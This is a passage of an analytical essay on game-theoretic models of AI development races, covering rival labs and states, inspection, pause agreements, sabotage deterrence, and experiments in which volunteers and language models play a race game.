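The payoffs in this example are invented, and the lags come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. If all that mattered was who first reached AI better than top human experts, the leader could stay paused for three years and still win, because the follower's research is much slower. The shrinking deadline therefore matters most if a country could do something decisive with a temporary lead.

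### News that a rival has stopped

In the models so far, firms learn late that a rival has sped up. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms learn late that a rival has stopped. Stopping is permanent in their model and the danger lasts only while some firm is still developing, so a firm that stops first is counting on its rival to notice and stop too.

Perfect transparency limits how far the race can go. Suppose the profit formula is the same as before, but α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. A firm whose rival has stopped increases its profit at a rate of 0.5 by continuing, so it stops once the hazard reaches 0.5. If both firms are still active at that point, each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop immediately. Stopping therefore ends the danger for good, and neither firm wants to continue.

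Fudenberg and Koh describe this ceiling as the point at which a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the gain from continuing because it ignores the profit it will lose as its rival advances. If both firms advance together, profit grows at only 0.25, so they would do best to stop together once the hazard reached 0.25.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.01 a year and doubles every year. It reaches 0.25 after 4.6 years and 0.5 after 5.6, and the extra year raises the total chance of disaster from 29 to 51 per cent. Seeing each other's moves perfectly does not prevent the extra year, because a firm that stopped at 4.6 years would leave its rival to carry on alone until 5.6. Stopping is permanent, so the firm cannot threaten to restart. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, such threats might support an earlier stop,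 but they might also keep a race going past the ceiling.

If news that a rival has stopped arrives at a random time, at rate ω, the average delay is 1/ω. A player that receives the news learns that its rival has stopped, but not when. A player that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still developing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

To isolate the effect of delay, Fudenberg and Koh use an example in which the race is already past the ceiling. The hazard λ is constant at 1, the discount rate *r* is 0.1, and α and β are as above. (These values break the paper's assumption that *r* is greater than α − β, but every payoff below is still finite.) With time measured in years, two firms that keep racing have a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year. If news were instant, both would stop at once.

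Per unit of current profit, a firm's future is worth 1/0.1 = 10 if both stop now and 1/0.85 = 1.18 if both race forever. A firm that stops while its rival never finds out gets 1/1.35 = 0.74. If its rival will stop on hearing the news, the value of stopping first is

0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35).

This exceeds 1.18, the value of racing forever, when ω is above 1/15. In general the threshold is

ω = *r*α/(λ − α + β).

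Below the threshold, racing forever is self-enforcing. Neither firm will stop first, because the disaster is too likely to happen before the other firm learns of the stop. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist, but the firms won't necessarily end up in one. Above the threshold, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example, if they survive that long.

At an ω of 1/15, news of a rival's move takes an average of 15 years to arrive, while the disaster takes an average of one year, so the news has only a 1-in-16 chance of arriving first. A firm will take that chance because a mutual stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing. More danger and stronger rivalry (a higher β) lower the threshold because they reduce what a firm can expect from an endless race. Greater profit from progress and greater impatience raise it.

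Firms can still delay for a long time above the threshold. Each would like the other to stop first, because the last firm to stop ends up slightly ahead. When news travels fast this prize is small, since the second firm hears of the stop soon after it happens, but the cost of both firms carrying on stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh use this to put a limit on how far past the ceiling firms will go in any equilibrium. In the example, the limit applies once ω is above 18.3, which is an average delay of about 20 days, and it works out as

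1/ω + 13.6/(ω − 18.3).

| Average delay of news | Average overshoot, at most | Chance of disaster, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days (ω = 50) | 0.45 years | 36% |
| 4 days (ω = 100) | 0.18 years | 16% |
| 9 hours (ω = 1,000) | 0.015 years | 1.5% |

These are worst cases, and the true overshoot may be much smaller. But in these cases, news of a rival's moves must arrive much faster to guarantee a quick stop than to rule out an endless race.

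All this depends on the danger ending when development stops. If the risk instead persisted at the level already reached, a firm would stop only to keep it from growing. In the example, where the hazard is constant, stopping would then achieve nothing, and both firms would race however quickly they saw each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a higher hazard could even prolong such a race, because firms that already face great danger have little future left to protect.

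### Trust, and the temptation to wait for proof

A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop even if the news arrived. Fudenberg and Koh express trust as the odds that the rival is rational and not a "crazy type", so odds of 0.09 mean a probability of about 8 per cent.

Two rational firms can stop racing in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows, if it trusts its rival enough for the risk to be worthwhile. Faster news of a rival's moves makes this easier because a rational rival responds sooner. Alternatively, both can stop on a date they both expect, without waiting for news. Each firm is then tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news makes a joint stop harder because a firm loses less by waiting for that proof.

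For each speed of news below about 0.91, the two requirements divide trust into three zones. With an average delay of two years (ω = 0.5), they are:

| Trust | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low (below 8.7%) | In every equilibrium both firms race until disaster |
| Medium (8.7% to 17.4%) | Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever |
| High (above 17.4%) | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever is limited |

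In the high zone, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most (L/T)², where L is the lower limit of the zone and T is actual trust, both expressed as odds. This maximum is 24 per cent at 30 per cent trust and 4.4 per cent at 50 per cent trust. But if trust of 50 per cent is accurate, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one firm is crazy, and then the race does not end, whatever the other firm does.

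At trust odds of 0.09, restraint breaks down as news gets faster, then returns as news gets faster still. The next table gives a firm's expected payoff from each plan. The first two columns of payoffs assume that a rational rival stops immediately, the third that it stops when it hears the news, and the last that nobody stops.

| Average delay | Stop together | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever |
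|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years (ω = 0.3) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year (ω = 1) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months (ω = 2) | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news takes 3.3 years to arrive, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm would rather stop together with its rival. When it takes a year, waiting is better, so neither firm stops at the agreed date, and because stopping first is still worse than racing, no rational firm stops at all. When it takes six months, stopping first is better than racing. The first change occurs at ω of about 0.43, a delay of 2.3 years, and the second at about 1.79, a delay of just under seven months.

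Above 1.79, stopping becomes possible again, but the result is weaker than before. The firms still can't stop together, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is more attractive than ever, so one has to stop first and the other follow. With a six-month delay, two rational firms could still have up to a 90 per cent chance of racing forever. Even with instant news, that chance could be as high as 30 per cent.

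In the example, this effect also requires trust to be between about 7 and 12 per cent. Above that range, stopping first becomes worthwhile before stopping together breaks down, so faster news never removes both. Below it, stopping together was never possible, so faster news can help but cannot hurt, though under 4.7 per cent no speed of news can help. The result is therefore a weak argument for slower inspection in general, but a good reason not to assume that modestly faster inspection must make things better.

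### Why information can be dangerous in one model and useful in another

Armstrong and colleagues found that letting teams know one another's capabilities can make a one-shot race more dangerous, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut safety. In the repeated models, a firm that finds out too late what its rival is doing usually has more reason to race. If it can see its rival keeping to a slower pace, it can stay slow too, and its rival knows this. The two results are compatible because the first concerns hidden capability and the second concerns hidden conduct. The deployment lag in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also hides conduct, since the two firms start level and both know it.

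The low-trust case in *Racing to Ruin* is an exception to the rule that seeing a rival's conduct helps. Armstrong's reason does not apply, because the firms already know how capable they are when the race reaches the ceiling. Learning of a rival's moves sooner does harm because it lets each firm wait for the other to go first, and this matters only because each doubts that the other would ever stop.

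Hidden capability can also make restraint harder. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader but with as much computing power could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. A leader that did not know which follower it faced would have to prepare for the faster one, which takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter.

A small change to the repeated dilemma shows how the two kinds of secrecy interact. The discount factor stays at 0.9, but racing alone now yields 6 a round if the labs are close in capability and 4 if they are far apart, with both cases equally likely. If neither lab knows the gap, racing alone yields 5 on average and the labs can sustain pacing with a lag of up to six rounds, as at the start of this section. Once they learn the gap, the longest lag that still allows pacing falls to four rounds if they are close and rises to ten if they are far apart.

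| Detection lag | Gap unknown | Labs know they are close | Labs know they are far apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 rounds | Pacing holds | Pacing holds | Pacing holds |
| 5 or 6 rounds | Pacing holds | Pacing fails | Pacing holds |
| 7 to 10 rounds | Pacing fails | Pacing fails | Pacing holds |
| 11 rounds or more | Pacing fails | Pacing fails | Pacing fails |

Emery-Xu and colleagues also found these opposite effects in a one-shot race. In the repeated race, learning the capability gap changes the outcome only when detection is slow. Labs that can respond to each other's conduct within four rounds can reveal their capabilities without endangering restraint. With a lag of five or six rounds, revealing them would end restraint whenever the labs turned out to be close.

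## What talk, inspection and threats add

Detection lets a lab learn what its rival has already done. The labs can also tell each other what they intend to do before either moves. Economists call such statements cheap talk if they bind nobody, come with no proof and leave the payoffs unchanged. Cheap talk therefore matters only if it changes what the listener expects.

### Promises that nobody enforces

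In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) apply two tests to a promise. A promise is self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, talk changes nothing because a promise to pace fails both tests. A lab gets a higher payoff from racing whether or not its rival believes the promise, and it wants its rival to pace whether it plans to pace or race itself.

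In the stag hunt, where racing alone brings only 2, the promise is self-committing, because a lab that expects its rival to pace does better by pacing too. But the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that a player who means to defect also wants the other to cooperate. A lab that plans to race gets 2 if its rival paces and 1 if its rival races, so it would make the same promise as an honest lab, and the rival learns nothing from it.

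Farrell and Rabin take this objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help considerably in bringing players to the better equilibrium. The experiments in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) give both sides some support. Talk moved players towards the better equilibrium, but agreements were fragile in games where each player had a strict preference about what the other did.

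AI races are probably games of this fragile kind. In the earlier example, where each state that races adds a 22 per cent chance of disaster, a racing state gets −1 if its rival stops and −15.7 if its rival races too. It would therefore gain almost 15 by talking the rival into stopping.

Talk might also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has both a cooperative and a racing equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin describe two competing firms, one of which proposes that both cut output and return to full competition if either cheats. Each firm would want to keep this bargain if it expected the other to, but a firm that meant to cheat would also propose it. They add that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion behind the law that such talk works.

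### How a small doubt becomes a race

Talk can do more when rivals are unsure of each other's motives. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that each decide once whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. Building costs a government *c*, but brings an advantage worth µ if the other holds back. Each government knows its own *c* but not the other's. If its *c* is below µ, it builds whatever the other does. If its *c* is higher, it builds only if it thinks the other is likely enough to build.

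Suppose *d* is 10, µ is 0.4 and each government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. Then 5 per cent of governments always build. A government that expects its rival to build with probability *p* will build if

*c* < µ(1 − *p*) + *dp*.

With *p* at 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.88, and 11 per cent of governments have costs below that. But governments can foresee this, so *p* is at least 11 per cent, and at that level 18 per cent would build. Repeating this reasoning gives 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100 per cent. The only equilibrium is for both governments to build, although in nine pairs out of ten neither is the kind that always builds.

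In general, the fear spreads to everyone if, for every cost *c*, the share of governments with costs below *c* is at least *c*/*d*. It doesn't reach everyone if low costs are rare enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a rival is either rational or crazy, with no slightly nervous types in between to spread the fear, so firms with enough trust can still stop.

Baliga and Sjöström then let the governments exchange messages before choosing. If the more aggressive governments were supposed to say "hawk" and the rest "dove", the aggressive ones would lie, as Aumann's objection implies. But another arrangement works, in which governments with the lowest and highest costs both say "dove" and those in the middle say "hawk".

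- If both say "hawk", neither builds.
- If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build.
- If both say "dove", the high-cost governments hold back and the low-cost ones build.

The middle governments say "hawk" because they care most about doing the same as their rival, and saying it guarantees that they will. Low-cost governments say "dove" because they want to build while a peaceful rival holds back. High-cost governments also say "dove", because "hawk" would draw them into more arms races. If both governments say "dove", each knows the other is not in the middle group, whose presence had allowed the fear to spread. Each still faces some risk that the other is lying.

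Without talk, both governments always build. With talk, Baliga and Sjöström's equations give the following results for the same example, where a lower µ means the always-building type is rarer.

| Governments that always build | Neither builds | One builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

In the first row, 19 per cent of governments say "dove" and build anyway, nearly four times the share that would always build. Baliga and Sjöström's example of such a lie is the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British one without intending to comply. There is also always an equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

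Their result depends on µ being small, so that leading is worth little and being left behind is very harmful. If moving first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, and they say their results on talk are then irrelevant. People who expect the first superintelligence to be decisive believe that moving first in AI does bring a large advantage.

### Warnings that a rival may not believe

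Labs can also talk about danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs, each with private evidence about an approaching risk. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The labs may fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which they fear losing their position in the race and so require too high a level of risk before they act. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring about a joint response. Disclosure can also backfire, because a rival has less reason to trust what a lab shares if the lab selects its evidence to make the danger look worse.

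Aumann's objection applies again to a lab's warning of danger, because the lab gains from its rival slowing down whether or not the danger is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival sees a 10 per cent chance of serious danger and expects the lab to report any real danger. A warning raises the rival's estimate to 69 per cent if it thinks the lab would give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there was no danger, but only to 18 per cent if it thinks the lab would do so half the time.

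According to the paper, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. To do that, the rival would probably need either a similar model of its own or access to the other lab's model, which is a form of inspection. Rivals with similar models are close competitors, and in the one-shot race models, close competitors have the strongest reason to cut safety.

### What inspectors can see

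Inspection that revealed cheating at once would make a promise to disarm much easier to trust, because a state that cheated would gain nothing beyond the arms race it would have had without the agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if inspection had no side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon and however slow the other side's response. Both states would save the cost of arming. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain pacing for much the same reason when there is no detection lag.

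Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Inspectors who visit a military base can learn how to attack it, or that the rest of the army is weak. A deal therefore requires the monitored state to be open enough for its rival to detect cheating, but not so open that the rival would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

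In Gan's agreement between two countries, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 and a race is worth 1. With these payoffs, inspectors need at least a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. If inspectors with a chance *q* of catching a cheat also learn enough to make a race worth 1 + 3*q* to their own side, their government will keep the deal as long as 1 + 3*q* is no more than 2.5, so any *q* from 32 to 50 per cent works. If they learned enough to make the race worth 1 + 5*q*, the upper limit would be 30 per cent, which is below the 32 per cent minimum, so no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

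Coe and Vaynman's cases include Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq expected the United States to use what inspectors saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because of Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to arms that each superpower could monitor from outside.

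The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure indicates the stakes but doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspection could have prevented. Coe and Vaynman also have evidence from policymakers' own assessments that the problem affected negotiations.

Their theory has mixed implications for AI. They expect a ban on producing nuclear material to be easier to verify than a ban on turning it into weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, while weapons work is small and easy to disguise. A big data centre resembles a reactor in size, but the programs running inside it are much easier to disguise. AI also has many civilian uses, and Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit military competition without giving those up. An inspector who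 examined a training run closely enough to identify it might also learn research secrets that would help a rival catch up.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safest at sites owned by civilian firms with no part in national security. Private AI laboratories might meet that condition, unless the armed forces come to rely on the same companies and data centres.

### How much inspection an agreement can pay for

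Inspection also costs money, and Gan asks when it would cost more than an agreement is worth. His test is meant for proposals like Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence but wants to delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. In 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, they pause development until 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. Both sides also make their research transparent.

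Gan's game covers the decisions at a single review date within a pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each secretly chooses whether to keep the pause or advance. If inspectors detect one country's advance in time, the other can restart its own programme.

He builds the payoffs from assumed values. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Control over the technology is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them advances secretly without being caught. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do.

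| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances unanswered | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The threat to restart is credible because a country that has caught its rival gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

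Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme, and let *w* be the response window, the number of months before the programme overtakes the rival. To deter a secret advance, *m* must be at least

ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*,

where 2.2 is the gap between the payoffs for advancing unanswered and for racing, and 1.5 is the gap between the payoffs for cooperating and for racing. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. Neither will pay more than 1.5 for it, since it would then prefer the race. The two conditions are compatible only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.9 months.

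As the window shrinks during the pause, enough monitoring becomes more expensive.

| Months into the pause | Window for catching the follower | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. The agreement can hold until month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. Even before then, racing remains an equilibrium if each country expects the other to cheat.

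Gan recalculates this date under different assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
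| The leader would get 55 per cent of control in an open race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making the pause safer. If it reduces the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent, the value of keeping the pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country is less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is enough.

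The pause in this example lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, a secret programme would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement does not break down at that point.

An agreement is more fragile when the leader expects to do better than its rival in an open race, because the follower then has less to gain from cooperating. If the two countries are instead equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts one of them ahead. No amount of monitoring can prevent that, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not decisive. In Gan's example, equals can sustain an agreement until month 12.4 if only a lead of 12 months is decisive, but not at all if six months is enough.

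None of these dates is a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also an assumption. His pause is also shorter than Plan A's, at three years instead of five, and begins earlier, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering.

The results depend heavily on the assumed risks, and a greater danger can make an agreement both more valuable and harder to enforce. In Gan's simulations of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 2.3 per cent if they complete the three-year pause. At first, the threat to restart the race isn't credible, because a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather lose control of the technology than restart. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive.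 If the risk from racing is instead 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only 0.1 months.

Gan's model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and, as he notes, leaves out the loss of security that Coe and Vaynman describe. That loss might be considerable under Plan A. If transparent research made the leader's discoveries easier to copy, inspectors would also have less time to catch a secret programme.

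### Enforcement by sabotage

In Gan's game, a country responds to cheating by going back to the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more direct threat. Under its Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI before it succeeded. The paper compares this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear standoff. But unlike a nuclear power, which can retaliate after an attack, a saboteur has to act before the other side's project is finished.

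If it works, the threat of sabotage has the same effect as the fine in the first section. Take the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that sabotage leaves the target with 0. If a state that races alone suffers successful sabotage with probability *q*, racing is worth 5(1 − *q*). A restrained state might also suffer sabotage by mistake, with probability *f*, so restraint is worth 3(1 − *f*). The threat works when

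*q* ≥ 0.4 + 0.6*f*.

If the saboteur never attacks a restrained state by mistake, *q* needs to be only 40 per cent. If a restrained state has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked anyway, *q* must be 52 per cent. If the saboteur cannot tell a racing state from a restrained one, *q* and *f* are equal and racing is always better, however destructive the sabotage.

States would therefore have to see much of each other's work. To enforce a pause, inspectors only need to find out whether a rival is still developing AI. A state deciding when to sabotage a rival's project must also judge how close the project is to superintelligence, so hidden capabilities become a problem as well as hidden development.

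AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states could not observe rivals' AI projects well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but better algorithms can matter just as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to notice and respond, and development may be spread over many sites. A state could miss a real project or attack something harmless, such as a stockpile of chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service.

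Even accurate information might not prevent war. A state close to superintelligence would expect an attack and might strike first, and its rival would know this. Each side would also have an incentive to understate its progress, much as the labs in the early-warning model have an incentive to exaggerate danger. Spies sent to assess a project's progress could also steal its research.

Another objection is that the power to sabotage may not last. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that developers may use AI to make their systems reliably secure against cyberattacks. A state would then have to either attack physically, which carries a greater risk of war, or let its rival continue.

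*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. States would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so the aim should be to make those threats more stable. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threats would prevent a race. If states can only guess at each other's projects, they may still attack too late or hit the wrong target.

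*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends greater transparency into data centres, among other measures, to help states distinguish dangerous projects from acceptable ones. Transparency would reduce mistaken attacks but worsen Coe and Vaynman's problem. An inspector who confirms what a data centre is doing also learns where it is and perhaps how to disable it, and under MAIM the inspector's government has already threatened to do so.

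## Experiments with people, language models and war games

The models in the earlier sections make assumptions about how players choose, usually that they calculate what is best for them, to answer questions such as whether a state threatened with sabotage would back down or hurry. Researchers have begun to test these assumptions by having volunteers, language models and teams of experts play out AI races. The stakes are trivial compared with those of a real race, but the players' choices can show whether they match a rival's restraint and what they do when they can act in secret.

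### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had online volunteers play a version of Han's theoretical race in pairs, with each player running a company. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

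Players also earned points in each round. Each got 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all that player's points from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

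These rules give the following expected points for a race of exactly nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | Unsafe once, rival always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

At 10 per cent there is no dilemma, because two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At the higher risks, a player who had to be always Safe or always Unsafe would face a stag hunt, in which a Safe player with an Unsafe rival gets only 5.4. However, players choose afresh in each round, and a single Unsafe move against a rival who stays Safe wins the whole prize at little risk. If the rival answers with an Unsafe move in the next round, the two are level again, and at a maximum risk of 60 per cent the player who first chose Unsafe ends up with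 56 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. But from the fifth round on, there is a 20 per cent chance that the race ends before the rival can answer.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted.

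In the main analysis of 338 players, people chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60 and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. The true rates at the two higher risks could still differ by a few percentage points, but probably not by a lot. The incentives partly explain why these two rates are so close. One Unsafe move in nine rounds carries a 6.7 per cent risk when the maximum is 60 per cent and a 10 per cent risk when it is 90, a small difference when the prize is 100 points. The incentives do not explain why people chose Unsafe in more than half the rounds. A winner who did so 56 per cent of the time had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything at the 60 per cent maximum and a one-in-two chance at 90.

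Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When players reliably copy whoever earns more, Unsafe play dominates at 10 and 60 per cent and Safe play dominates at 90 per cent. To fit what people did, the researchers had to make the model's players respond so weakly to payoffs that a player who met a strategy earning 50 points more would adopt it only 62 per cent of the time.

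Their clearest finding, from an unplanned analysis, was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). An effect of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent. In the type of model they had registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.282 (p = 0.057), which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. That model gives each pair its own baseline, so the larger coefficient may partly reflect some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout.

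The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When both players had just been Safe, the one who was further behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this is statistically significant only if the analysis controls for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.048 with the control, 0.113 without). Position also depends on earlier choices, because a player who takes risks pulls ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these results are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

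The most useful result for companies is that players responded to their rival's last move. This works in both directions, since a player who had just seen a Safe move was more likely to play Safe. Restraint in the repeated models depends on this sort of response. But a setback in the experiment harmed only the player who had it, so players did not have to fear a rival's recklessness the way firms do when one disaster would ruin them all. People playing alone for £2 may also be more or less willing to take risks than a company's board.

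The study also provides no evidence about secrecy, because players in every version saw each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

### The chance of another round

All these races had the same chance of continuing, so they do not show how the prospect of later rounds affects restraint either. Economists have studied this effect with the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has no final prize and no disaster. After each round, a random draw determines whether the game continues, and the chance of continuing serves as the discount factor.

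In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games of this kind with games of a fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and the size of the effect closely matched what the theory predicts. This supports the claim that competitors can sustain restraint in a race that will certainly end, as long as nobody knows when.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many repeated-game experiments. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but cooperation was common only when it remained worthwhile despite considerable doubt about what the other player would do.

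This condition is stricter than the one for equilibrium. In the repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, pacing can be an equilibrium at any discount factor of at least 0.5. But a lab that is unsure whether its rival plays grim trigger or always races should pace only if it is confident enough that the rival plays grim trigger.

| Discount factor | Confidence needed that the rival plays grim trigger |
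|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

Two labs could in theory keep to a safe pace at 0.55, but each would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would do the same. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar problem near their lower cutoff, where pacing is barely worth more than racing and a small doubt about the other firm is enough to make racing the better choice. If companies behave like the people in laboratory experiments, they will often race in conditions where pacing is possible in the models.

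Fernández Domingos and Han compare their own players to the people in these experiments, who mostly use reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Tit for tat is more forgiving than grim trigger because a player using it returns to restraint once its rival does. But a player can't copy its rival's last move if that move is hidden.

### Language models in the same race

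In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the race from the volunteer experiment. Before interpreting any choices, they checked whether a model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model, 685 test questions.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
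| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Working out the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen could reproduce the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to track the race. Its choices also depended on details that should not matter. The researchers presented the same game through different stories and replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed Qwen's choices when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe.

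Pham and colleagues then compared seven other models, each playing against itself, with the human volunteers. The table covers six of the seven models and gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds. The last column shows which feature of the race best predicted a player's later choices, and that feature's share of the total predictive weight.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
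|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Being ahead or behind (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk (see below) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move (48%) |
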